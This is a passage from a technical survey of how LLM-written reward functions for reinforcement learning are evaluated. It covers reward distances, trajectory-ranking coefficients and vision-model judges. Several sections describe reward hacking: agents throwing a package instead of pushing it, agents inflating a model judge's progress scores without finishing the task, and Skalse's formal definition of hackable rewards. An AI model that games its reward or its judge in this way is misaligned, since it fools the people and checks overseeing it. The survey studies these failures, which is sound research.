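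*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) argues that estimating V can take about as much computation as training an agent, which these distances are meant to avoid. The paper focuses on EPIC and DARD when the data cover few transitions. A grid of 100 squares has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. The paper adds further averaging terms to make the distance less sensitive to missing transitions. The problem is worst when the rewards exist only as numbers in a log, because reward code can be run on any transition that someone can construct.

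### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

All these distances need a reference reward, and for a new task there usually isn't one. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from Muslimani and colleagues, replaces it with a person's ranking of trajectories. For each pair of trajectories the person has compared, one checks whether the reward gives the preferred one the higher return. The coefficient is

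σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

where P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and Q the number on which they disagree. X₀ counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y₀ pairs that tie only for the person. The result runs from −1, for opposite rankings, to 1, for identical ones.

Suppose a person wants a humanoid robot to push a package to a target, and ranks four runs from best to worst. A generated reward gives them these returns:

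| Run, best first | Return |
|---|---|
| Gentle push with the hands | 8 |
| Push with the torso | 7 |
| Throw | 10 |
| No delivery | 1 |

Four runs make six pairs. The reward's ranking differs from the person's on two pairs, because it ranks the throw above both pushes, and matches on the other four. With no ties, the coefficient is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33.

A plain success test would give the three deliveries 1 and the failure 0. It orders three pairs as the person does and ties the other three, so its coefficient is 3/√(6 × 3), or 0.71. It scores higher because it never reverses the person's ordering, though it does not discourage an agent from throwing.

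The coefficient has the same weakness as EPIC because it counts every pair equally. Returns of 8, 1, 2 and 3 would give a coefficient of 0, even though the gentle push earns the most. The original reward has a higher coefficient, 0.33, even though it favours the throw.

Rescaling a reward doesn't change the coefficient. Potential-based shaping doesn't either, as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same state or the same distribution of states. Otherwise, shaping can reverse the order of a pair, because the amount it adds to a return depends on the starting state.

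### Two studies with practitioners

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners. The task was Hungry-Thirsty, a game on a four-by-four grid in which an agent tries to avoid hunger but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Participants saw a ranking of 12 trajectories, supposedly from a domain expert, and chose between two reward functions at a time. Each participant made four choices with the reward functions alone, four with their coefficients as well, and four with the coefficients and a plot comparing the rankings.

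| | Rewards only | With coefficient | With coefficient and plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of choices that trained the better agent | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Mental workload, from 1 to 7 | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Average time | 661 | 334 | 393 |

The improvements in choices and workload were statistically significant, but the differences in time were not. The times also do not include the work of ranking the trajectories.

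The study provides limited evidence about human preferences, because the expert's ranking came from the number of steps without hunger, the same task metric used to decide which agent was better. Most of the choices were also between rewards of very different quality. In 11 of the 12 pairs listed in the paper, agents trained on the worse reward scored below 2, while an optimal agent scores about 96. The results show that the coefficient helps people avoid very bad rewards when the ranking reflects the true objective, but not that it can separate two fairly good ones.

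A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used real preferences. One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, in which an agent lands a craft between two flags, and picked the better clip in each pair. Eleven practitioners then tuned the eight weights of a reward function. Five saw the return of each clip under their current weights, and the other six saw both the returns and the coefficient.

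Agents trained on the final rewards from the group with the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the group without it. The difference was significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were very small and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. Agents trained on Lunar Lander's own reward succeeded 100% of the time. The work was also laborious, averaging 44 adjustments per person with the coefficient and 50 without. When the researchers had a computer fit the weights to the preferences using a smooth version of the coefficient, the success rate was 70%.

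### The Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient

In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (AAAI 2026), Wang, Ou and colleagues argue that a set of pairwise comparisons may be too coarse to tell a good reward from a mediocre one. They propose the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), which starts from pairs of trajectories, one preferred and one rejected, and builds a longer ranking of policies between them.

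The method first trains a policy to imitate the rejected trajectories. From the preferred ones, it estimates Q(s, a), the return an expert would get after taking action a in state s. It then moves the imitating policy π towards the expert in small steps:

new π(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) × exp(Â(s, a)/α)

Here Â(s, a) is the expert's estimate of how much better action a is than the policy's average action, and α sets the step size. Wang and colleagues prove that with exact estimates, each policy in the sequence is better than the one before. The same policies' average returns under the candidate reward give a second ranking, and PPAC is the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, averaged over the starting states.

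Tests of the method used five reward functions of known quality in DoorKey, a grid world with a key and a door, and HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Two of them added a bonus for an unrelated second goal.

| Reward | Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, both tasks | PPAC, DoorKey | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Reference with shaping | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
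| Small bonus for a second goal | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant (DoorKey) or random (HalfCheetah) | −1.0 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient gave the sound and the flawed rewards the same perfect score, while PPAC separated them. But the test put the coefficient at a disadvantage, because every pair compared a run by a fully trained agent with one by a half-trained agent. Any reward function that gave the fully trained agent more reward therefore scored 1. Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking a varied set of trajectories. If the set had included a run in which the agent pursued the second goal, the coefficient might have been lower for the flawed rewards.

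The same experiment gives another sign that STARC is hard to estimate. On HalfCheetah, the estimated distance was larger for the shaped reference (0.67) than for the reward with a small second goal (0.25), even though the shaped reference is equivalent to the original and the other reward is flawed.

PPAC also makes the strong assumption that the preferred trajectories come from an expert who is optimal for the person's true goal. This assumption fails when someone is only picking the better of two poor runs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that with few comparisons, the estimate of Q becomes unreliable and the guarantee that each policy improves on the last no longer holds.

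### What each measure needs

| Measure | Standard of comparison | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | A reference reward | A sample of transitions, and reward values for arbitrary pairs of states |
| DARD | A reference reward | A sample of transitions and a model of the dynamics |
| STARC | A reference reward | Samples from the environment and an estimate of V |
| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | A person's ranking | Trajectories with matching starting states |
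| PPAC | A person's choices between pairs | Near-optimal preferred trajectories, and an environment in which to run the policies |

On a benchmark, the reference is usually the reward the developers wrote. A small distance from it means only that the generated reward has similar strengths and faults. For example, the expert's kettle reward has no term for pouring, and a generated reward could share that omission.

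Human judgements can sometimes replace the reference reward function. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how to compute EPIC distance from people's yes-or-no labels, for tasks where the only question is whether the goal has been reached. Conversely, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient can compare two reward functions if one of them supplies the ranking of trajectories. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses it this way because training agents in its environments would take too many resources. The paper calls the coefficient a strong measure if the set of trajectories is large and diverse.

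### How the sample can hide an error

Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to show what happens when the sampled transitions miss part of the environment. In a maze with a goal, Mirage matches the reference reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. They compared Mirage with a sound reward learned from preferences, using transitions from three sources.

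| | Mirage | Reward learned from preferences |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC distance, random actions | 0.017 | 0.069 |
| EPIC distance, expert's actions | 0.00005 | 0.100 |
| EPIC distance, mixture of both | 0.397 | 0.057 |
| Return of trained agents (reference: −5.2) | −30.4 | −5.6 |

Random movement rarely reached the distant spot, and the expert had no reason to go there, so Mirage looked like the better reward on either sample alone. The fault showed up in the mixture because the expert's actions took the agent round the wall and random actions then moved it away from the goal.

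A ranking of trajectories can have the same gap. If the humanoid's runs don't include the throw, the remaining returns are 8, 7 and 1, in the order the person wants, and the coefficient rises from 0.33 to 1. The reward hasn't changed, so an agent trained on it may still learn to throw.

Muslimani and colleagues suggest getting varied trajectories from agents partly trained on different rewards, or from human demonstrations. The first option requires some of the training the measure was meant to avoid, though the same trajectories can be reused for many candidate rewards. They also checked how many trajectories are enough. Across 54 reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty, coefficients from 12 trajectories had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with those from 1,200, and 25 trajectories raised it to 0.93. But they drew the small and large sets in the same way, so any behaviour the agents never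 produced would be missing from both.

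## Do agents trained on generated rewards follow the instruction?

The direct test is to train the agent and compare its behaviour with the whole instruction, because a sample of runs can miss what an agent will learn to do. Lee and colleagues did this on 16 robot tasks, using a vision-language model as the judge. On four humanoid tasks, agents trained on rewards from their system, Reward Design Agent, scored 0.70 for following the instruction, and agents trained on rewards from Eureka scored 0.47, although Eureka's agents reached the goal slightly more often. Lee and colleagues did not compare the judge with human raters, and some of its scores look wrong.

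### How Reward Design Agent revises a reward

Reward Design Agent keeps Eureka's loop of writing rewards, training agents on them and revising them, but gives the model images of the trained agents as well as numbers from training. GPT-5 first splits the instruction into roughly five to ten subtasks, then writes reward programs with terms for each subtask. It writes four programs per round for ManiSkill's tabletop tasks and eight for HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot.

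After training, GPT-5 reviews three runs of each agent. It uses images from the run and the values of the reward terms to score each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, and gives a written reason. The program with the highest average score wins the round. GPT-5 may then reword one subtask, and it revises the code to fix the failures it described. The search lasts five rounds and takes 20 to 40 GPU hours for a ManiSkill task and 240 to 360 for a humanoid task.

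### Success and alignment

Lee and colleagues measured each agent's success rate and alignment rate. The success rate is how often an agent passes the benchmark's own success test. For the alignment rate, GPT-4.1 rates five videos of each trained agent four times each, from 1 (an unrelated or failed attempt) to 5 (every action and goal is as intended). Each task has three training runs and therefore 60 ratings, and Lee and colleagues average these and convert the result to a scale from 0 to 1. They used GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-5 to reduce the risk that the judge would favour its own output.

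Eureka also used GPT-5, with the same instructions and the same amount of training. The human rewards are the dense reward that comes with each benchmark and the benchmark's success test, which is used as a sparse reward.

| | Reward Design Agent | Eureka | Human, dense | Human, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill (12 tasks), alignment | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| ManiSkill, success | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
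| HumanoidBench (4 tasks), alignment | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| HumanoidBench, success | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The paper's text gives 0.25 and 0.08 for the dense human rewards on HumanoidBench, but its charts and the results for individual tasks give 0.16 and 0.05.

On ManiSkill, the difference in alignment between the two automated systems comes from two tasks. Eureka never succeeded on the charger task. When the task was to lift a peg and stand it upright, Eureka's agents passed the success test every time but had an alignment rate of only 0.46. On the other ten tasks, Eureka was slightly ahead, at 0.96 against 0.94.

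The humanoid results vary much more from task to task.

| Task | Reward Design Agent: alignment | Success | Eureka: alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push an object | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Deliver a package | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| Open a door and go through | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Basketball layup | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The package task is the clearest example of two systems reaching the same goal in different ways. Both almost always delivered the package, but the judge rated their behaviour very differently.

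Each system did better on the measure closer to the one it used to choose rewards, as one would expect if both searches worked. Reward Design Agent chooses programs using a model's assessment of the agent's behaviour and led on alignment, while Eureka chooses them by success and led on success. It therefore matters whether the alignment judge is independent.

### Pushing the package

The instruction is to walk to the package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to the goal. The success test checks only whether the package is within 0.1 metres of the target, measured horizontally. Eureka's agents threw the package. In an early round of Reward Design Agent, the humanoid crouched and pushed the package with its torso.

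GPT-5's review of one such run gave the seven subtasks scores of 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, an average of 0.64. It noted that the hands made weak, uneven contact, and concluded that the rewards for moving the box outweighed the reward for touching it. It reworded the third subtask to require both palms on the rear face throughout, then changed the code. In simplified form, the change is:

```
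# Reward for touching the box
hand_contact = (left + right) / 2

# Added in the revision
both_hands   = min(left, right)
forward      = forward_motion * both_hands
progress     = closeness_to_goal * both_hands
```

Here `left` and `right` are scores between 0 and 1 for each hand. If one hand is at the centre of the box's rear face and the other is a metre to the side, the scores are about 0.98 and 0.007, so the smaller score is far below their average of 0.49. Multiplying by the smaller score removes almost all the reward for moving the box with one hand, or with neither.

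Over the five rounds, the alignment rate on this task rose from 0.30 to 0.68. The success rate reached 1.00 early and stayed high, so an engineer who watched only that number would have had no reason to continue after the second round.

The new code still doesn't test for contact. The environment code in the prompt lists the positions of the hands but no contact forces, so GPT-5's code scores each hand by its distance from the centre of the rear face. A hand 2 centimetres short of the surface gets about 90% of the credit. Two palms 20 centimetres either side of the centre, a natural way to push a box, score only 0.36 each. The revision notes list no change to the success bonus, so an agent that threw the package onto the target might still collect it.

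The first reward that Lee and colleagues print for this task has other faults. One term rewards a pelvis height of 1.65 metres, which the code gives as the robot's standing height but is probably the height of its head. With the pelvis at about 1 metre, the term is practically zero, so it does not discourage crouching. As with the charger reward, the agent could also earn more by not finishing the task, and here the environment code shows that the episode ends on success. Finishing earns a single reward of about 9. An agent that stands with its hands on a motionless box just outside the tolerance could earn roughly 0.7 per step, or about 35 in total at the discount factor of 0.98.

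In the run that GPT-5 reviewed, the box stopped close to the target and stayed there until time ran out. GPT-5 attributed this to imprecise placement. An incentive to wait could also explain it, but the reward terms in GPT-5's review have different names from those in the printed reward, so the example seems to combine several candidate rewards.

How far the torso push departed from the instruction depends on which task description is used. HumanoidBench has no written descriptions, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own, and their paper contains two for this task. The short one requires contact but doesn't mention hands, so a torso push arguably satisfies it. The longer one, in the appendix, specifies using both hands.

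### What visual feedback adds

To find out which part of the system matters, Lee and colleagues added its components to Eureka one at a time. They averaged the results over the charger and package tasks, with three training runs each.

| System | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| + start training from the previous round's best agent | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| + GPT-5's review of each run | 0.82 | 0.83 |
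| + subtasks (the full system) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The review accounts for nearly all the improvement in alignment. Lee and colleagues attribute this to visual feedback, but GPT-5 also receives the values of the reward terms throughout the run and an instruction to look for unnatural or unintended behaviour. A version with the same instruction and reward values but no images would show how much the images contribute.

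The evidence that subtasks raise success is weaker. A single training run succeeding instead of failing on one of the two tasks could account for the increase from 0.83 to 1.00. In the main results, the full system averages 0.83 on the same two tasks, no better than the version without subtasks. The number of candidates per round may explain the difference between the full system's two results. Its scores in this experiment match those for eight candidates, while the main charger runs used four. With one candidate per round, alignment was 0.46 and success 0.20.

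### Problems with the alignment scores

The basketball result is the hardest to accept. GPT-4.1 gave agents trained on Reward Design Agent's rewards a perfect alignment rate, although none passed the success test. The judge's instructions require agents to meet all goals for a top score. Lee and colleagues report that rewards for catching the ball kept agents from learning to throw it into the basket. Without this task, the humanoid alignment rates are 0.60 for Reward Design Agent and 0.46 for Eureka, and Reward Design Agent's lead shrinks from 0.23 to 0.14.

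The problem is milder in the charger task. The alignment rate is 1.00 and the success rate is 0.67, so the judge appears to have given full marks to some agents that failed. A miss just outside the 5-millimetre tolerance is hard to see in a video of a whole table.

It is also unclear how Lee and colleagues calculated the rates. They say they divided the average rating by 5, but the lowest possible rating is 1, so every rate should be at least 0.2, and many are lower. All 64 rates for individual tasks and methods are multiples of 1/24, after rounding, although sixty ratings on a five-point scale could produce much finer steps. The pattern would fit six ratings per task, for example, which would make each rate much noisier than the description suggests.

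There are four humanoid tasks with three training runs each, so one unusual run can noticeably change an average. The judge and the model that chooses the rewards are also both from OpenAI. If GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 miss the same faults, such as a hand that hovers beside the box, the search will keep those faults and the judge won't count them.

### Human ratings in VIRAL

In *VIRAL*, Cuzin-Rambaud, Komlenovic and colleagues (2025) asked people whether the trained agents followed the instruction. Their system uses small open models, with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B writing the code. It reads a description of what the agent observes instead of the environment's source code. The user can state the goal in text, as an annotated image, or both.

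Twenty-five annotators watched videos of trained agents in four simple environments, including a lunar lander and a motorway. There were 120 videos, ten for each combination of environment and prompt type, and the annotators gave 1,777 sets of ratings. They used a five-point scale to rate whether they understood the instructions and whether the agent followed them. Ratings for understanding averaged 4.89, so confusing instructions can't explain low ratings for whether the agent followed them. Those ratings averaged 2.14, close to "disagree", for goals given as images, and were higher for text prompts.

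The best videos were much better than the average ones. The table gives the average rating of the top video out of ten.

| Environment | Image | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 3.41 | 4.92 | 4.83 |
| Lunar Lander | 3.83 | 4.92 | 4.93 |
| Swimmer | 4.19 | 4.14 | 3.41 |
| Highway | 4.44 | 4.06 | 3.91 |

A user who can watch ten agents and choose one will therefore often get something close to what they asked for. This is much less likely if they train only one agent, at least with an image prompt.

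Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues also tried feedback from a video model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which described what the lander did. One round of this feedback improved success by 18.33% on average over ten runs. They measured success by safe landings, not by the annotators' ratings, so the result doesn't show that video feedback makes agents follow instructions more closely.

### Sportsmanship in Gran Turismo

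The best comparison between a model judge and people comes from a racing game study, *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025). It gave GPT-4o the goal "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". Good sportsmanship, like much of what people want from an agent, is easy to recognise but hard to write as a formula. GPT-4o saw a commented list of the game's state and action variables, not its full source code.

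The system searched for reward functions over four rounds without using a task metric. In each round, it trained agents on five reward functions, and GPT-4.1 compared the agents in pairs, using video and game data, to find the best one. One of the researchers then watched that agent and wrote comments for GPT-4o to use in the next round.

For the final evaluation, each agent started last in races against 19 of the game's built-in opponents. Michel Ma and colleagues disqualified agents that spent too long touching other cars or driving off the track. They set each limit at the worst value among five copies of GT Sophy, an existing agent that beats top human players. GT Sophy learned from a reward that experts had refined. They ran each version of the system ten times.

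| | Five agents per round, human comments | One agent per round, human comments | Five agents per round, model comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final agents within the limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Final agents with a better average place than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

When a model's description of the agent replaced the researcher's comments, seven of ten agents broke the limits. The same judge picked the winners in both five-agent versions, so judging pairs well was not enough to prevent this, because the better of two agents may still behave badly. The prompt also told the model not to say whether the behaviour it described was good or bad, which left out much of what a human reviewer would contribute.

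To test the judge itself, ten people who knew the game compared pairs of agents by watching videos.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One person with another | 78.5% |
| GPT-4.1 with people, video and game data | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1 with people, game data only | 71.5% |
| GPT-4.1 with people, video only | 63.0% |

Guessing would give 50%. Given both kinds of input, GPT-4.1 came close to the rate at which people agree with each other. Given video alone, it got less than halfway from 50% to that rate, even though the people also had only video. Lee and colleagues' alignment judge is also GPT-4.1 working from video alone. Racing may be harder to judge from video than a robot pushing a box, so the 63% doesn't carry over directly to their tasks, but it is a reason to run the same check on them.

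Michel Ma and colleagues also asked for two unusual behaviours, racing in reverse and drifting as much as possible. They judged that one run of each was enough to get the behaviour, but gave no ratings. These requests are a useful test because a reward copied from ordinary racing would fail them.

### How well models judge robot videos

Other studies have compared model judges with known outcomes. In *OSCAR* (2026), GPT-5 judged 100 videos of real robots, half of them successes, and matched the human label on 78. *RoboReward* (2026) used a five-point scale of progress and found an average error of 0.81 points for GPT-5 and 0.89 for the newer GPT-5.2. An error of 0.81 points is about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly the size of the gap between Reward Design Agent and Eureka on the humanoid tasks. Averaging many ratings would reduce random errors but not a consistent bias towards one kind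 of behaviour.

Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) ran the broadest test, *FailBench*. They asked 13 models whether robot arms had succeeded in each of 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance, and GPT-4o had 0.69. The models did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved. On assembly tasks that depend on physical contact, none scored above 0.60. When the evidence was ambiguous, the strongest model the researchers could inspect tended to predict success, and more reasoning didn't help. Cropping the video to the important region raised Gemini's score by about 2 points.

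These results suggest that a model judge can tell a throw from a push more reliably than a firm grip from a near miss. The comparison is loose, though, because FailBench has no humanoids and covers only whether a task succeeded, not how it was done. It also leaves out the largest current models, which may do better.

### When a search optimises the judge

A judge that is accurate on ordinary runs can become less reliable once agents train to raise its scores. *SOLE-R1* (2026) used models such as GPT-5 and Gemini to supply the reward directly. The usual failure was reward hacking, in which agents raised the model's estimate of progress without completing the task. The models often mistakenly gave credit when an object was close to its target or lined up with it.

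Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *CriticHack* that training can make an agent succeed more often and also do the wrong task more often. They trained a robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a model that scores videos. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of runs in which the robot failed and opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own measure of completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

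Their explanation uses a standard result about training that limits how far a policy can move from its starting point. At the optimum, each kind of run becomes more or less common according to

new share ∝ old share × exp(score / β)

where β sets the strength of the limit. Before training, about 17% of runs succeeded, 14% opened the wrong drawer and 69% failed in other ways. Suppose the judge scores the first two kinds 0.6 and the rest 0.2, with β = 0.4. The new shares are then 30%, 25% and 45%. Both kinds of drawer-opening become more common because both score better than the failures they replace.

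Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was a wrong-drawer run, where chance would be 50%. The usual accuracy check doesn't reveal this weakness because it averages over all failures, most of which were easy to tell from successes.

Reward Design Agent optimizes less directly against its judge, because GPT-5 only chooses among at most 40 programs per task and suggests changes, while the code supplies the reward during training. But the search still favours whatever GPT-5 overrates. Checking the judge once, on early agents, may not be enough, because *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) found that as a policy improves, its remaining failures can become harder for a fixed visual judge to detect.

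## Does repeated revision bring the reward closer to the goal?

Every reward search needs a way to choose which program to keep after each round. Eureka uses the task metric, and Reward Design Agent uses a model's review of each agent's behaviour. Over several rounds, the search raises the score it uses for this choice, so the reward gets closer to the goal only to the extent that the score measures the goal.

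The language model has some influence too, because it rereads the task sentence in every round. If the sentence mentions holding a box, the model may write a term for holding it. But whether the term is kept depends on the selection score. If holding the box makes deliveries less reliable, programs without the term will score higher and be selected. If holding it has no effect on the score, the term stays or disappears by chance.

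Suppose a search for the package task selects reward functions by the share of packages delivered, and someone separately records how often the robot keeps its hands on the package. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Round | Winning agent | Delivered | Delivered with hands on the package |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pushes, but often loses the package | 50% | 45% |
| 2 | Pushes steadily | 80% | 75% |
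| 3 | Throws | 95% | 0% |

The first two rounds of revision improve both numbers. In the third, the delivery rate rises again but the other number falls sharply, so anyone tracking only the delivery rate would see steady progress.

### When a higher score can mean worse behaviour

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition of this risk. They compare a proxy reward, which the search or the agent tries to increase, with the true reward, which stands for what the person wants. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the proxy, and J₂(π) its expected return under the true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, with

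J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The agents from rounds 2 and 3 are such a pair, with the delivery rate as the proxy.

In one example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each room equally. One proxy reward function rewards cleaning only the attic, and another rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom.

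| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Proxy: attic only | Proxy: attic and bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. The two-room proxy also leaves out part of the goal but never reverses the owner's order for any two sets of rooms. An omission is harmless here if the missing parts together matter no more than any single part that remains.

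This safety depends on the robot behaving predictably. Suppose one policy always cleans the attic and nothing else, which earns 1 under both the two-room proxy and the true reward. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. It earns 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 under the true reward, so the proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if policies may act at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy doesn't remove the problem.

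For a finite set of policies, there are always less trivial exceptions. This matters for a reward search, which selects one of perhaps 40 or 80 trained agents. The selection score does no harm if it ranks those agents correctly, and a person can check the ranking by watching them. Within each training run, though, the learning algorithm searches a far larger set of policies for ones that earn a high reward from the generated code, and nobody can watch them all.

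Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. It counts a pair of rewards as hackable even if the only problem is an excellent behaviour that has a low proxy score and that no training run would ever discover. A pair can therefore be hackable without hacking ever happening, and experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

### Six methods under the same conditions

Published reward searches are hard to compare because they use different models, learning algorithms and amounts of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, released in October 2026 by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, puts 14 of them into one framework called BIRD. Each method is a list of settings for the same program, so methods that share a step also share its code.

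The researchers compared six of the methods: Eureka, RF-Agent, Reward Design Agent, REvolve, R* and CARD. REvolve keeps several separate populations of rewards and creates new ones from the best. R* swaps components between rewards and tunes their numbers automatically. CARD revises a single reward in each round. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards without seeing the environments' original ones. Each search ran five rounds of eight programs, except CARD's, which used about a tenth as much training.

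The 21 tasks came from four benchmarks. Ten were Meta-World robot-arm tasks, five were simple MuJoCo tasks, and two were HumanoidBench tasks (walking and crawling). The other four came from Assistax, in which a robot arm helps a person with jobs such as eating or scratching an itch.

REvolve did best on every benchmark except HumanoidBench, where Reward Design Agent was ahead. None of the other methods consistently beat the rest. The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks, and only four clearly helped:

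- keeping the version of each agent that earned the most from its own reward, instead of the final version
- summarising the feedback for the model
- picking winners by task success
- showing the model the last four turns of the conversation

Including the environment's source code in the prompt had no clear benefit. This result is hard to interpret because, when the code is left out, some of the methods give the model a summary of the environment that contains much of the same information.

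Revision made little difference overall on the ten Meta-World tasks. When the researchers ran Eureka with 80 programs per search, one round of 80 unrevised programs did about as well as five rounds of 16, with success differing by only 0.01. With 16 programs in total, revision helped on three of the harder tasks and made no clear difference on the other seven. Ma and colleagues had found in 2023 that revising programs beat drawing extra first attempts. The results may differ because a stronger model leaves less to fix after its first attempt. Several of the Meta-World tasks are also easy enough that most reasonable rewards solve them. The researchers add that later rounds mostly adjust the weights of existing terms and rarely change the structure of the reward.

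They then built two methods from Reward Design Agent. They tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks and kept the one with the highest task success, which beat Reward Design Agent by 0.21 on those tasks. This method, ERA-U, selects candidates by a model's rating of how fully the agent completed the task. The other, ERA-S, is identical except that it selects them by the benchmark's own success signal or reference reward. Across all 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first on benchmark score and ERA-U second. Since only the selection signal differs, this is fairly good evidence that a search improves most on the measure it selects by.

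### Does the reward move towards the reference?

If revision corrects a reward's mistakes, one might expect the reward to become more like the one an expert wrote. An appendix to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tests this by measuring the EPIC distance between each round's best reward and the reference reward. EPIC distance ignores potential-based shaping and differences of scale. The test covers Eureka, Reward Design Agent, CARD and the Gran Turismo method, with ten searches for each method and task.

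| | Meta-World, ten tasks | MuJoCo, four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the reference | About 0.2, or 0.3 for the Gran Turismo method | 0.3 to 0.45 |
| Distance for random rewards | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Change over five rounds | Slight rise for every method, at most 0.06 | Eureka +0.06, Reward Design Agent +0.08, Gran Turismo method flat, CARD −0.10 |
| Rank correlation between distance and benchmark score | −0.08 | +0.08 |

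The rewards resembled the reference from the start. A distance of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of 0.92 after shaping is removed (1 − 2 × 0.2²). But revision didn't bring them closer. Across 40 method-task combinations on Meta-World, the distance fell significantly in one and rose significantly in ten. CARD's improvement on MuJoCo came mostly from two tasks where its first rewards were little better than random.

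The near-zero correlations mean that rewards closer to the reference didn't reliably train better agents, although the correlation reached 0.4 or −0.4 on some tasks. The correlations may be weak partly because there was little variation to explain, since most of the Meta-World rewards were about equally far from the reference and many agents had nearly perfect scores.

The choice of sample also limits the result. The researchers sampled transitions from agents that were already good at the task, so the distance covers only states that a successful agent visits. It could miss a flaw elsewhere in the environment, as it did for the Mirage reward when the sample came from an expert.

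### Two rewards that disagree with the expert's

Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the expert rewards. Ma and colleagues show two that correlated negatively but scored higher than the expert rewards, and suggest that such rewards reflect counterintuitive design principles. The code of the two rewards points to different explanations.

The first is for opening a cabinet door. It has a correlation of −0.30 with the expert reward and a normalised score of 11.98, on a scale where the expert reward scores 1. In simplified notation, it is

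R = 1/(1 + 20d) + e^(−20f) + e^(20x)

where d is the distance from the gripper to the handle, f is the total distance from the two fingers to the handle, and x is how far the door is open. The first two terms can never exceed 1 each. The third is 1 when the door is closed and about 2,440 at 0.39, where the door counts as open. Almost all the reward therefore comes from opening the door, which is what the sentence asks for. A few enormous values can also distort a correlation, so the negative figure is no reason to doubt this reward.

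The second reward is for turning an object in the Shadow Hand. Its correlation is −0.26 and its normalised score 1.45. Its rotation term is

e^(−0.5m), with m = min(q·g, 1 − q·g)

where q and g are the quaternions for the object's orientation and the target. A comment in the code explains that the minimum keeps m between 0 and 1, but m can be negative.

| Turn still needed to reach the target | Signs of the quaternions | q·g | Rotation term |
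|---|---|---|---|
| None | Same | 1 | 1.00 |
| 120 degrees | Same | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 180 degrees | Either | 0 | 1.00 |
| 120 degrees | Opposite | −0.5 | 1.28 |
| None | Opposite | −1 | 1.65 |

When the signs agree, the term gives an object facing completely the wrong way as much reward as one in the target position. When the signs are opposite, the term increases all the way to the target, which may be how the agent learned the task. This shape is more plausibly a coding mistake than a new design principle, but the reward still beat the expert's on the task metric.

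### Two explanations, and how to tell them apart

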